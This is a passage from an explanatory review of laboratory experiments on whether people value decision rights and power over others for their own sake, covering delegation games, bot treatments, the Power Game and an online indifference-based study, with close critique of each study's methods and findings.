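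The average for teams combines two groups with very different results. In 21 of the 30 teams, neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up during the discussions, and these teams valued the delegation lotteries only 8.6% more than the control lotteries. In the other nine teams, at least one member reported one of these problems, and the gap was 38.7%. Members of these nine teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal about the minimum effort before discussing it (33%, against less than 10% in the other teams).

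Buffat and colleagues conclude that smoothly working teams care mainly about the instrumental value of a decision. Alternatively, people who talk a problem through may make fewer errors, and part of the 17% found for individuals may be error. The data don't show which explanation is right, and nine teams are too few to support much of a theory. Under either explanation, power over the agent has no special role, since the members of both kinds of team had the same power over him.

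Even if all of the 17% is real, it doesn't show what people value about the decision right. A principal who delegates loses her power over the agent and at the same time becomes subject to the agent's power. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the value of holding the right from the possibly negative value of being subordinate to someone else who holds it. In the published 2014 version, they describe the two possible motives as a desire to affect someone else's payoffs and an aversion to being affected by someone else's decision (quoted in Neri and Rommeswinkel).

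Examples from outside the laboratory have the same ambiguity. Bartling and colleagues mention the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which failed in 1998 because the top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. The executives may have wanted to control the merged company or disliked the thought of a rival controlling them.

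### Replacing the agent with a computer

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) separated these motives by varying whom the principals faced. They kept the ten games and the lotteries and ran the experiment with students in France and Japan. Some principals faced a human agent, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program (a bot), with nobody else's earnings at stake. A third group faced a bot that made decisions on behalf of a passive participant.

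The principals knew that the bot always picked the project that paid more to its own side and drew its effort at random between 0 and 100. Because a principal named a minimum effort, she didn't have to guess how hard either the bot or a person would try.

With the bot alone, a principal has no one to rule and no one to escape from. If she still values the right, she must want her own decision to take effect, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance and which is close to what other researchers call control. When the bot acts for a passive person, keeping the right also gives her power over that person's earnings, though no human being will decide hers if she gives it up. With a human agent, keeping the right also protects her from another person's decisions. The average values of the right, in points, were:

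| Who decides if she delegates | What keeping the right gives her | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot | control | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A bot acting for a passive person | control and power | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A human agent | control, power and non-interference | 41.3 | 19.3 |

Subtracting one row from another isolates each motive. The value of power is the difference between the results for the bot acting for a passive person and the bot alone:

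France: 42.4 − 36.5 = 5.9 points

Japan: 31.4 − 40.9 = −9.5 points

The value of non-interference is the difference between the results for the human agent and for the bot acting for a passive person. It is about −1 point in France and −12 points in Japan. The value of self-reliance is the value of the right to decide when the principal faces only a bot. It is 36.5 points (about 90 euro cents) in France and 40.9 points (about 120 yen) in Japan.

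Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. In France, the small positive value for power could easily have arisen by chance. In Japan, the estimates for power and non-interference were both negative, but too uncertain to say much more than that they gave no sign of a taste for either. (For comparison, Ferreira and colleagues calculate that the Swiss principals had valued the right at 27 points on average, which is between the French and Japanese figures for a human agent.)

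These results surprised Ferreira and colleagues, who had expected all three motives to matter. Because the bot drew its effort at random, they ran additional treatments to test whether principals disliked leaving their earnings to chance. This dislike was not significant.

If the game confuses principals so that they generally demand too much of the other side, the mistake should raise the value of the right by about the same amount in all three versions. The subtraction would then remove it from the estimates for power and non-interference, but not from the estimate for self-reliance, which comes from one version alone and includes everything the method fails to remove. The experiment is therefore better evidence that power adds little than that people strongly value carrying out their own decisions.

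These results can't show that power adds nothing. Each version had 41 to 58 principals per country, and people differed a good deal in how they valued the right, so a taste for power worth a few points on average, or a stronger taste among a small minority, could easily go undetected. The negative Japanese estimate might also combine some people's enjoyment of power with others' reluctance to be responsible for a stranger's pay.

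If the result is right, a manager who is reluctant to delegate may be self-reliant rather than fond of power. A self-reliant manager needs only to carry out her own decisions and, unlike someone who loves power, doesn't need anyone to have power over. Ferreira and colleagues note that a flatter organisation, with fewer subordinates, could satisfy her just as well.

### Power as information

Neri and Rommeswinkel began by defining power mathematically. In the 2018 version of their paper, they start from the idea that a person has power over somebody when her preferences affect what happens to him. Taking the action isn't enough. Someone who must draw a card from a box holding only one card has acted, but the result would have been the same whatever she wanted.

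They call each set of preferences that a person might turn out to have a type. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be the type who prefers card A or the type who prefers card B, and that Ben will receive one of the cards. Ann's power over Ben is the amount of information that her type carries about his outcome. For each combination of type and outcome, one calculates

log₂ [probability of the outcome given her type ÷ overall probability of the outcome]

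and then takes the average over all the combinations, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If Ann has full control, Ben always receives the card she prefers. He receives card A with probability 1/2 overall, but with probability 1 when she prefers it. The logarithm is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = log₂ 2 = 1, and the same is true for card B, so her power is 1 bit.

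If a coin toss decides, the probability of card A is 1/2 whichever card she prefers. The logarithm is then log₂ 1 = 0 for every combination, so she has no power. Under this measure, as under Penrose's, getting the card she prefers by luck does not count as power.

In between, suppose Ben's card matches Ann's preference 75% of the time. Then her power is

0.75 × log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.5) = 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

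So influence halfway between a coin toss and full control gives her less than a fifth of the maximum. A measure like Dahl's, which is a difference between two probabilities, would instead give 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The choice of formula matters little in the experiment, because the player who wins the decision fully controls which card both players get.

Neri and Rommeswinkel define a person's freedom in the same way, as the information her own type carries about her own outcome. They define interference as the information other people's types carry about her outcome. Freedom is close to control, and non-interference means avoiding interference. They also make the measures increase with the money at stake, because being able to change someone's pay by 60 points seems to be more power than being able to change it by 10.

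In the experiment, held in Cologne in October 2013, 244 students played a card game in pairs. In the standard version, there are two boxes, each containing a card A and a card B. Every card has one side for each player, and a player earns more when her side of the selected card is green than when it is red. Each player is equally likely to prefer either card, independently of what the other prefers. Neither player learns which card the other prefers.

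One player bids between 0 and 100 points for the right to choose a card, before she knows which card she will prefer. The computer draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays the price, looks at her own side of each card in one box and selects a card for both players. If her bid is too low, she pays nothing and the other player selects a card from the other box. Because she pays the random price instead of her own bid, her best strategy is to bid exactly what the right is worth to her.

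In one round, green was worth 75 points to the bidder and red was worth 25. The other player would pick the bidder's better card only half the time. As in the example of the two offices, for a bidder who doesn't mind risk, the right to choose was therefore worth half the difference, or 25 points, as a means of getting that card.

A person who dislikes risk should bid more than 25, because choosing replaces a gamble with a certain payment. To allow for this, the experimenters later asked every participant to choose between certain payments and gambles with similar prizes. They could then estimate what each bidder would have offered if she had cared only about her own payoff and its risk.

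On average, bids exceeded that by about 20% of the stake, which is the difference between the green and red payoffs. With a stake of 50 points, the excess was roughly 10 points, a little under one euro. Neri and Rommeswinkel consider this about as large as the effect that Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found in their delegation game.

To test whether power was the reason, Neri and Rommeswinkel let the bidder's choice of card affect the other player's earnings in only half of the rounds. In the other half, he earned 70 points from either card in her box. Bids did not differ significantly between the two kinds of round when the bidder's own payoffs were identical. A taste for power best explained the behaviour of about 5% of participants in these sessions, or 8% by another statistical criterion.

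In separate sessions, the bidder's box contained a single card, which was always green on her side. If she won, she got the higher payoff but had nothing to choose, so she could not affect the other player through her choice. Apart from the payoff, the right only protected her from his decision. People still bid too much. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 77% of these participants.

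In the two-card sessions, the corresponding figure was 56%, but disliking interference and liking freedom would lead to the same bids in those sessions. Neri and Rommeswinkel attribute the bids to interference because people overbid by about as much in the one-card sessions, where winning gave them no choice to make. If they had enjoyed choosing, they should have overbid more when there were two cards. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the one-card sessions, where the analysis covered only 22 bidders.

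The estimate for interference is also a remainder. Neri and Rommeswinkel measure it by comparing bids in the card game with answers to the questions about gambles, and they acknowledge that any other difference between the two tasks could contribute to it. For example, someone who gets carried away by bidding would appear to dislike interference.

The weak evidence for power has a different problem, which is that the bidder never knows which card the other player prefers. Whichever card she picks has an even chance of giving him the higher payment. Neri and Rommeswinkel designed the game this way to keep kindness and spite out of the choice of card, and they concede that someone who likes power may find it unsatisfying. Russell defines power as the production of intended effects. By that definition, the bidder hardly has power over the other player's earnings, because she determines them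 but cannot intend any particular result.

Kindness may still have affected the bids. In one pair of rounds with identical payoffs for the bidder, the other player would get 75 points if he chose the card himself, 70 if the bidder won the round without power, and an average of 50 if she won the round with power. A considerate bidder should therefore have offered less in the round with power, so equal bids could mean that her reluctance to hurt him cancelled out a taste for power. Neri and Rommeswinkel tested whether a dislike of unequal earnings could explain the overbidding by varying what the other player started with. They found weak evidence that people dislike being ahead, but still concluded that interference was the main reason for the overbidding. This leaves open whether consideration for the other player hid some taste for power.

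In an experiment by Ertac and colleagues (2016), participants were willing to pay to make their own decisions and, to a lesser extent, to make decisions for others. Paying to decide for someone else may reflect a taste for power, or a belief that one will choose better than that person would.

### Reasons that concern oneself

Ferreira and colleagues found that people want their own decisions to take effect and don't mind interference, while Neri and Rommeswinkel found nearly the opposite. The two results can't both hold in general, but the experiments measure different things. In the delegation game, the principal has already chosen a project and an effort level when she learns whether her choices will count, whereas a player in the card game bids before she knows what she will want. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that wanting to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish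 for independence, while the prospect of choosing later does not.

If Neri and Rommeswinkel are right, experiments on trust suggest that people keep decisions because they dislike interference. In studies by Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), people demanded better odds to let another person determine their earnings than to let a random device do so. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed this to fear of betrayal, but acknowledged that a dislike of giving up control to another person could also explain it.

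Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, tried a simpler method. She found pairs of lotteries that each participant valued equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them. The right to choose therefore had no value as a means of getting a better lottery. If the participant didn't buy the right, the choice was left to chance in some versions and to another person in others.

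On average, participants did pay, and they paid more when the stakes and risks were high. Meemann attributes this mainly to a wish for self-determination, close to what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. A dislike of interference mattered only when the lotteries involved losses. This suggests that the earlier experiments may conflict partly because their circumstances differed, and that people may care more about who decides if the decision could lead to a loss.

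Whichever explanation is correct, it concerns the decision-maker's own life. A person who wants her choices to count, or who doesn't want a stranger to set her pay, could have what she wants alone on a desert island. The experiments give good evidence that many people will give up some money to keep a decision right. They also undermine the assumption that a boss who refuses to delegate must enjoy power over her staff.

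These experiments are weaker evidence that a taste for power doesn't exist. Whenever they offered power over another person's earnings, the decision-maker's own earnings depended on the same decision, and she probably thought about those first. Any taste for power would have shown up only as a small difference between two larger, uncertain numbers. In the Power Game, the buyer earns the same whatever she chooses for the stranger, so she can't be paying to control her own earnings or to protect herself from someone else's decisions.

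## Will people pay to set a stranger's earnings when they gain nothing?

Pikulina and Tergiman test what a buyer in the Power Game is paying for by selling her the right to choose the stranger's payment and later offering her the same payments without that right.

### The same outcome with and without the choice

In Part I of the game, a participant sees ten offers like the one described earlier. In each one, she can leave herself and the stranger with $12.30 apiece, or pay to set his earnings at any amount up to $16.30. Nine of the prices run from zero to $2 in steps of 25 cents, and she sees them in random order. In the last offer the price is −$0.25, so she earns 25 cents if she sets his earnings.

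In Part II she only chooses between two fixed pairs of payments. For every offer she accepted in Part I, one pair is the outcome she bought and the other is the equal split she gave up for it.

Suppose a participant paid $1 in Part I to set the stranger's earnings and gave him $9. In Part II, she can choose $11.30 for herself and $9 for him, or $12.30 each. If she paid the dollar because she wanted him to have $9, perhaps out of spite, she should choose the first option and give up a dollar again. If she chooses the second, she hadn't paid to give him $9. In Part I, her dollar also let her choose any other amount up to $16.30 for him, which she can't do in Part II.

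Her taste for power, *d* in the earlier notation, is the highest price she will pay in Part I minus the highest she will pay in Part II. Because of the 25-cent steps, a measured difference of 50 cents could reflect a true difference anywhere between 25 and 75 cents.

The offers she declined also come back in Part II. If she refused to pay $1, she now chooses between the equal split and a pair that gives her $11.30 and the stranger $14.30. The second pair leaves her with $1 less than the equal split and him with $2 more. If she takes it, she is willing to pay to help him, though she wouldn't pay when she had to set his earnings herself. Pikulina and Tergiman count this as a dislike of power.

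### What the students paid

In February 2018, 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University played the game, in sessions of up to an hour. They earned $18 on average, including $7 for taking part. The computer secretly made half of them buyers and half of them strangers, but asked everyone to decide as if they were buyers. At the end it drew one decision at random for payment, and nobody learned which decision it was or which role they had held. (The numbers in this section come from the working paper of August 2019. The *Journal of Public Economics* published the article in May 2020.)

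When choosing was free, 81% of the students chose for the stranger. Fewer did so as the price rose, but 64% paid at least once, and 8% accepted every offer, including the one that cost them $2, or 16% of their earnings.

In Part II, buyers gave up 55% of the outcomes they had bought at a positive price and took the equal split instead. At a price of $1.50, only 32% of buyers kept what they had bought.

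Pikulina and Tergiman sorted 178 students into types. These were the students whose choices were consistent, meaning that in each part the student accepted every price up to some level and declined every higher one.

| Type | Highest price in Part I | Highest price in Part II | Share of the 178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (cares only about own earnings) | zero | zero | 47.8% |
| Taste for power only | above zero | zero | 27.5% |
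| Dislike of power only | below zero | zero | 0.6% |
| Social preferences only | above zero | the same as in Part I | 11.2% |
| Social preferences and a taste for power | above zero | above zero, but lower than in Part I | 4.5% |
| Social preferences and a dislike of power | any | above zero, and higher than in Part I | 3.4% |
| Unclassified | any | below zero | 5.1% |

About 28% of participants had a taste for power and no sign of social preferences, and 19% had social preferences of some kind. Pikulina and Tergiman also report that 36% had preferences about power "in any capacity", which includes about 32% who liked power and 4% who disliked it.

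Leaving out 110 inconsistent students could have distorted these shares. Pikulina and Tergiman also classified all 288 students, taking each student's limit to be the highest price she paid before the first one she skipped. On this measure, 25% had a taste for power only, 36% were standard and 26% had social preferences. Including everyone hardly changes the share with a taste for power alone, but it changes the other shares considerably.

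The students with a taste for power alone paid up to $1.08 on average, and just over half of them paid $1.25 or more, which is at least 10% of their potential earnings. But 15 of these 49 students paid only 25 cents. They are in the group because each made a single costly purchase, which they did not repeat in Part II and which momentary curiosity could also explain. Without them, the share of students with a taste for power alone falls from 28% to 19%.

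The $2 price limit could make the game undercount people with a taste for power. Ten students, about half of the group classified as having social preferences only, paid every price in both parts. If one of them would have paid $5 to choose the stranger's earnings but only $3 for the same outcome without choosing, she would still have been put in that group.

The dollar figures need more caution than the shares. A student typed in an amount every time she accepted an offer, but paid the price only if she was really a buyer and the computer drew that decision. If the computer gave each of the four tasks and each round within a task an equal chance, the probability was 1 in 88, so a price of $1 cost her a little over a cent on average. These odds don't matter if she wanted to determine what a real person took home, because her choice was as unlikely to take effect as she was to pay. But if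 she enjoyed the act of choosing, she got that enjoyment every time and almost never paid for it. The instructions told students to treat each round as if it were the only one that counted, and many probably did. Still, $1.08 may be far more than they would have paid if every purchase had been real.

After Part II, the students played Part I again. Pikulina and Tergiman reclassified them using their new prices, and 84% kept the same type, as did 82% of those with a taste for power alone. This is good evidence that the students had not paid by accident. It is weaker evidence that the types are stable, because the second classification reused their original answers from Part II and so did not test whether they would reject the outcome again.

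### How they used the power

If some buyers wanted a particular outcome and others wanted the choice itself, the two groups should have set the stranger's earnings differently. Students with social preferences gave the stranger $16.04 on average, and 91% of them always gave the full $16.30. Those with only a taste for power gave $9.91 on average, and their amounts covered almost the whole range.

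Students with a taste for power alone each gave different amounts from one round to the next, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of $2.61, compared with 11 cents for students with social preferences. Students also set the stranger's earnings twice when their own were $12.30, once at a price of zero and once in an extra round in which both players would otherwise get nothing. Of those with social preferences, 97% gave the stranger the same amount both times, compared with 41% of those with a taste for power alone.

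Part II also included 12 choices that had nothing to do with earlier purchases. In one, a student could take $6.60 and leave the stranger with $6.60, or take $6.20 and leave him with $12.30. Only 12% of students with social preferences kept the extra 40 cents, compared with 67% of those with a taste for power alone and 68% of standard students. When they could not pay for a wider choice, students with a taste for power alone were about as selfish as others without social preferences.

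Pikulina and Tergiman conclude that these students care little about what the stranger earns and enjoy being the one to choose it. The erratic amounts fit that conclusion, but the students may not be entirely indifferent. Both they and the standard students are supposed to be indifferent to the stranger's earnings. Yet among students who kept their type when they played again, those with a taste for power alone gave the stranger $9.41 on average when they chose for him, while the standard students gave $14.22. In another of the 12 choices, students earned $6.60 either way and decided whether the stranger got $6.60 or $12.30. In the full sample, 38% of those with a taste for power alone chose the lower amount, compared with 20% of standard students. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar gap, 50% against 27%. Some people who like power may therefore also like leaving others with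 less, as long as it costs them nothing.

Whatever their reasons, the students who paid for power left strangers worse off. A student who pays $1.08 and gives the stranger $9.91 leaves the stranger $2.39 worse off than if she had declined, and nobody receives the money that either of them loses. Pikulina and Tergiman infer that society is likely to be worse off when people like this allocate its resources. But someone with power in a real job may have to justify her decisions and keep dealing with the people affected, which nobody in the Power Game had to do.

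### Changing the range, the recipient and the chooser

In February 2019, Pikulina and Tergiman ran three variants with new participants, each changing one feature of Part I.

| Version | What the buyer gets | Consistent participants | Taste for power only | Their average highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sets a stranger's earnings, $0 to $16.30 | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| No increases | sets a stranger's earnings, $0 to $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
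| Charity | sets a payment to a charity, $0 to $16.30 | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Computer | a random payment to a stranger, $0 to $16.30 | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

In the version without increases, a buyer could only leave the stranger's $12.30 alone or reduce it, so she couldn't be paying for a chance to be generous. About a fifth of the participants still showed a taste for power alone. The difference from 28% could easily be chance, since it rests on ten people, but these participants also paid less for power, which Pikulina and Tergiman take as evidence that its value depends on discretion. Gidseg's *The Allures of Power* (2025) points out that this version both narrows the buyer's range of choices and removes the option of raising the stranger's pay, so it cannot show which change matters.

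The charity version keeps the full range of options but removes the other person. People who just like having many options should have been as willing to pay as before, but only two of the 50 participants showed a preference for power alone. Pikulina and Tergiman conclude that those who paid in the original version wanted a choice about another person.

The drop may exaggerate the difference between a charity and a person. Anyone who cares about the charity should pay for a large donation in both parts, and she is then classified as having social preferences even if she also enjoys choosing. People who would never take money away from a charity are also choosing from a smaller range than the screen shows.

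In the computer version, paying replaces the stranger's $12.30 with a random amount. Only one of the 47 participants seemed to want just to gamble with somebody else's money, though the erratic payments in the original game might suggest that buyers had this motive. The buyers wanted to decide the stranger's earnings themselves, not just change them. A person who pays for a random draw affects the stranger but intends no particular result, so she lacks power in Russell's sense. This may also help explain why earlier experiments in which people's effects on others were only partly intended found so little taste for power.

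### Some power or more power

The buyer still has power in Part II because she decides which of two amounts the stranger gets. Even in Part I, she sets his pay at $12.30 by declining. The game therefore measures how much people will pay to choose from a wide range instead of a narrow one. It doesn't compare having power with having none.

As a result, the game will miss some people who like power. Someone who enjoys deciding a stranger's earnings but is just as happy with two options as with hundreds has no reason to pay for the wider range and will look like a standard participant.

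The classification also assumes that a wider range means more power. To check this, Pikulina and Tergiman asked 102 people to read short stories about work and university life and rate a character's power from 1 to 5. In one story, a chief executive decides how to reward employees for suggestions. Readers rated his power at 2.66 on average when he announced a flat $50 for everyone and 4.04 when he announced bonuses of $15 to $75 depending on quality. They rated a manager's power at 3.06 when she recommended the same bonus for her whole team and 4.06 when she recommended higher bonuses for better workers.

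A professor, by contrast, scored about 3.5 whether he chose pass/fail grading or marks out of 100. Pikulina and Tergiman suggested that a wider range might mean more power over pay but not over grades. However, the appendix to their working paper prints the same sentence, announcing pass/fail grading, in both versions of the story. If readers saw the same sentence, the equal scores are not evidence that a wider range of grades adds no power. Pikulina and Tergiman listed the difference between pay and grades as a finding in the working paper's abstract but left it out of the published article's abstract.

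Two more stories varied whether the people affected knew who was making the decision, and the ratings did not change noticeably. In one of them, a manager recommends an employee for promotion and his boss has the final say. Pikulina and Tergiman compare the boss to the random draw that decides whether a buyer's choice counts, and infer that the draw does not reduce the buyer's power. But the boss has the final say in both versions, which differ only in whether the employees know this. Supporting the inference would require a version in which the manager's decision is final.

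### Other reasons for paying in Part I only

Any motive that leads people to pay in Part I but not in Part II will look like a taste for power. Boredom is an obvious candidate, because buyers get to make a second decision. In the main experiment, people who declined had to type one to five characters of their choice, so everyone had something to do, but this task was not very engaging.

In the earlier version, with 292 participants, people who declined had a little more to do because they chose their own earnings, up to $12.30. Of the 128 consistent participants, 42% had a taste for power alone, a higher share than in the main experiment. This only partly rules out boredom as a motive, since choosing one's own pay has an obvious solution and takes no thought. If a purchase cost only about a cent on average, even slight boredom could have prompted one. The charity version is better evidence,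 because buyers there had the same task and hardly anyone bought it for its own sake.

The same evidence helps address *experimenter demand*, the pressure to do what the researchers seem to want. A student might have paid because the experiment was plainly about choosing for the stranger. But in the earlier version, both answers led to a decision about somebody's money, so declining would have felt less like refusing to take part. A student who wanted to please the researchers should also have paid in the charity and computer versions, where the offer was just as prominent.

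Confusion doesn't seem to explain the results. After the experiment, 8% of the students with a taste for power alone said something had confused them, compared with 13% of the standard students and 6% of those with social preferences. In a check on whether students knew which payment was theirs, 98% preferred $12.30 for themselves and $9.60 for the stranger to the reverse. The exception is the unclassified group, nine students who would not take an extra 25 cents in Part II if it meant keeping the payment they had chosen for the stranger. Four of them said they had been confused.

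A buyer might also have wanted to *look kind* to the stranger, the experimenter or herself. The stranger could not have told that she had been kind, because he saw only his total earnings, which might have come from an opening task where everyone chose between fixed sums and a random payment of up to $16.30. If she wanted to impress the experimenter or think well of herself, she should have given the stranger as much as possible, since giving more cost her nothing once she had paid. Most students with a taste for power alone did not do this consistently, and buyers could not be generous at all in the version without increases.

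How generous a choice feels can also depend on the alternatives. Giving a stranger $16.30 may feel generous when the buyer could have given nothing, but less so when the alternative is $12.30, and a buyer who felt this way might pay in Part I but not in Part II. Pikulina and Tergiman reply that such people would keep their generous outcomes in Part II and give up only the mean ones, whereas students with a taste for power alone gave up both. But this is true by definition, since anyone who kept a costly outcome would be in a different group. In about 200 of the 509 outcomes that students gave up, across all prices, the stranger had gained more than the buyer paid. Some of those buyers may have enjoyed feeling generous more than they enjoyed power. This explanation doesn't work for buyers who gave the stranger less than $12.30.

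Guilt does not explain much either. A student who regretted cutting the stranger's pay might restore it in Part II, but she would have no reason to take back a generous payment. Guilt should also have made her kinder in the 12 separate choices and when she played Part I again, but the students who paid again gave just as erratically as before.

The students who kept a taste for power alone paid up to $1.24 on average in the first playing and $1.17 in the second. If people's tastes had changed during the experiment, so that they had had enough of power by Part II, they should have stopped paying for it.

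The order of the tasks is harder to dismiss. Everyone played Part I before Part II, which might have made them more selfish when choosing between fixed payments. Pikulina and Tergiman reply that the students behaved much like participants in two earlier studies who faced similar choices. That is true for several of the choices, but not all. 67% of the students chose $12.30 for themselves and $3.50 for the stranger over $10.50 each, compared with 27% for the equivalent choice in Charness and Rabin (2002) and 50% in Chen and Li (2009). The students may have been more selfish from the start, or Part I may have made them so. Testing a group that chose between fixed payments first would help to show which.

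A *wish for equality* is a smaller problem than it first appears. In Part II, students were again offered each outcome they had bought, alongside an equal split that would attract someone who likes equality. But a student could also have had the equal split in Part I by declining to pay, so if she paid, she wanted something besides equality. At most, someone who likes both power and equality would be misclassified as liking power alone. Pikulina and Tergiman estimate that this describes no more than 0.6% of the sample, the share who gave the stranger exactly $12.30 when they had $12.30 themselves.

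### Paying to destroy other people's money

The Power Game also offers a new explanation for a finding about spite. In experiments by Zizzo and Oswald (2001), Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), and Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), many participants gave up some of their own money to destroy other people's. But participants were much less malicious when experimenters offered only two fixed outcomes, one of which left both people poorer.

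A simple desire for others to have less does not easily explain why the format matters so much. Pikulina and Tergiman note that participants in the money-burning experiments could decide exactly how much to destroy, so they were paying for a choice as well as for someone else's loss. A person with a taste for power might pay for that choice and look spiteful because she can only use it to do harm.

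Behaviour in the Power Game fits this explanation. In 29% of purchases, the stranger ended up with less than the buyer. When the students were offered these outcomes again as fixed pairs, they gave up 72% of them, compared with only 23% of the outcomes in which the stranger had gained more than the buyer paid. Most of them evidently had not wanted the harm enough to pay for it alone. The version in which buyers could not increase the stranger's earnings is the closest to a money-burning experiment. A fifth of its participants paid for the power to reduce a stranger's earnings but then would not pay for the result.

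This doesn't prove that power was the motive in the earlier studies, which had different rules and participants. To test this, experimenters could let people destroy money and then offer them fixed outcomes with the same losses. They would also have to check whether apparent generosity reflects a taste for power, since a person with that taste would look kind in an experiment that only let her raise other people's pay.

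## Do later experiments with other designs find the same?

The Power Game measures what people will pay for more power over a stranger, not what they will pay to have any. Gomez-Martinez and Herz compare having power with having none. A participant either decides what two strangers earn or leaves the decision to somebody else. Gidseg's design is closer to the Power Game but lets participants choose how much power to buy. Both papers are unpublished drafts from late 2025, so their results may still change.

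### A choice between two equally good options

Gomez-Martinez and Herz start by finding two outcomes that a participant ranks equally. She chooses ten times between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. The first always gives each stranger 2,000 points. The second gives one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that varies between rounds, from 110 to 2,410. She earns 2,000 points whichever she picks.

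A computer program chooses each new amount so that her answer will reveal as much as possible. Suppose she switches to the unequal split somewhere between 1,590 and 1,610 points, so she is indifferent at about 1,600. The program can narrow her switching point to this range in about seven rounds if she answers consistently, and it uses the other three to check her earlier answers.

Her answers also show how much she cares about equality. Gomez-Martinez and Herz assume that a payment of *x*₁ to one stranger and *x*₂ to the other is worth

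*x*₁ + *x*₂ − γ|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

to her, where γ is the weight she puts on equality. The equal split is worth 4,000. The unequal split of 3,000 and 1,600 has a total of 4,600 and a gap of 1,400, so it is worth 4,600 − 1,400γ. Because she ranks the two equally,

4,600 − 1,400γ = 4,000, so γ = 600 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.43

In other words, she would let the strangers' total fall by 43 points to narrow the gap between them by 100. Someone who cares only about the total has a γ of 0 and is indifferent when the second stranger gets 1,000. Someone who won't let him get less than 2,000 has a γ of 1. The program uses the formula to choose each next question, but a consistent participant's point of indifference depends only on her answers.

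In the second step, the program shows her the same two options for two new strangers. She can choose between them herself or let another participant, the delegate, choose. Making the choice herself changes her points by an amount that varies over ten rounds, from a charge of 500 to a bonus of 500.

Unlike the Power Game, this method doesn't need to separate people who like power from people who are kind or spiteful. The way the two options are found already accounts for each participant's kindness or spite, so her price directly measures *d*, the value of being the one who decides.

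### A taste worth a few pence

In June 2023, Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people aged 55 or younger through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They recruited 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. The program could not find a point of indifference for 286 participants, often because they had picked the same option every time. These participants may have had extreme views about equality, followed a rule of thumb, or clicked without reading. The results below are for the other 1,514.

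| Participants | Share | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 41.4% | 163.5 points (13.6p) |
| Would not pay either way | 39.8% | none |
| Paid to avoid choosing | 18.8% | 93.9 points (7.8p) |

The average across all participants was 49.9 points in favour of choosing, or 2.5% of the 2,000 points each had for this step. At 1,200 points to the pound, that is about four pence.

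If nobody cared about power, careless answers should produce roughly as many positive prices as negative ones, but 627 people paid to choose and only 285 paid to avoid it. Even if all 285 negative prices were mistakes, and just as many positive prices were mistakes, that would leave 342 people, or 23% of the sample, who paid because they wanted to decide. If none of the excluded participants had a taste for power, including them would lower the share who paid to choose only from 41% to 35%.

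The size of the payments is harder to interpret. A participant could lose at most 42 pence by choosing, and the average payer gave up less than 14. Only one of the ten rounds counted, so the expected cost of agreeing to that price was about 1.4 pence, similar to that of a one-dollar purchase in the Power Game. People who do online studies for a few pounds may take pennies more seriously than most, but hardly anyone would think long about such small sums. Stating the sums in points may also make them look bigger, since 163 points sounds like more than 14 pence.

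People paid a similar share of what they had in the two experiments. Payers gave up 8.2% of their points in this experiment, and students with only a taste for power gave up to 8.8% of their $12.30 in the Power Game. This may be because a taste for power grows with the stakes, as the value of a decision right did when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs in Zurich. Or people who have no clear idea what the decision is worth to them may pick a modest fraction of the number on the screen. Gomez-Martinez and Herz gave everyone the same stakes, so their data can't separate these explanations.

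They argue that their figure is probably a lower bound, because people who enjoy this narrow kind of power would presumably enjoy broader kinds more. They add that people may enjoy power more when it is also useful, and this experiment was designed to make it useless. Both points are plausible, but real authority also brings complaints, blame and long meetings, so someone who likes splitting points between two anonymous strangers might not like running a department.

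### Were they really indifferent?

Gomez-Martinez and Herz repeated their analysis with only the 1,005 people who gave perfectly consistent answers in the first step, to check whether errors about indifference had inflated their estimate. The average payment fell only from 49.9 to 43.9 points, and the share at exactly zero rose from 40% to 45%. If such errors had caused most of the payments, the average should have dropped much further.

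The program finds these participants' point of indifference to within about 10 points. In such a participant's view, the worst a delegate could do is therefore equivalent to taking about 10 points from one stranger. The participant would have to care about the stranger's points many times more than her own to give up 163 points to prevent that.

People who follow a simple rule are a harder case. In the first step, 192 participants chose the equal split whenever the second stranger would otherwise get less than 2,000 points, and the unequal split whenever he would get more. The program then gave them a choice between 2,000 points for each stranger and a split of 3,000 for the first and 2,000 for the second. Someone who cares only about the worse-off stranger is indifferent between these. But someone who accepts any inequality that hurts nobody will prefer the unequal split, because the first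 stranger gets 1,000 points more and the second gets no less.

Another 113 participants always chose the higher total. Their options in the second step were (2,000, 2,000) and (3,000, 1,000), which have the same total. If they break ties by choosing the equal split, they aren't indifferent either. Gomez-Martinez and Herz consider both groups especially well measured because nearly everyone in them answered consistently, but a person can always follow a rule and still have a preference between options that tie under it.

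This problem could inflate the estimate, but it would not account for all of it. The two groups have 305 people, so even if all of them paid to get a better outcome, more than half of the 627 payers would remain.

It is less certain why those participants paid. If they did not choose, another person always did. A participant might have paid because she disliked the idea of the delegate having power, or because handing over the task felt like shirking. A version in which a coin toss replaced the delegate would help to separate these motives from a wish to decide. She might also have paid because she liked making choices of any kind. The charity version of the Power Game tested for this, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz ran no similar test, so their case that participants wanted power over *people* rests partly on that earlier result.

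Gomez Martinez's 2025 conference abstract, *Measuring Intrinsic Preferences for Power*, reports an experiment with the same two steps, the same six countries and the same sample size of 300 people per country. It is almost certainly an earlier account of the same study, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation.

### Buying as much power as one likes

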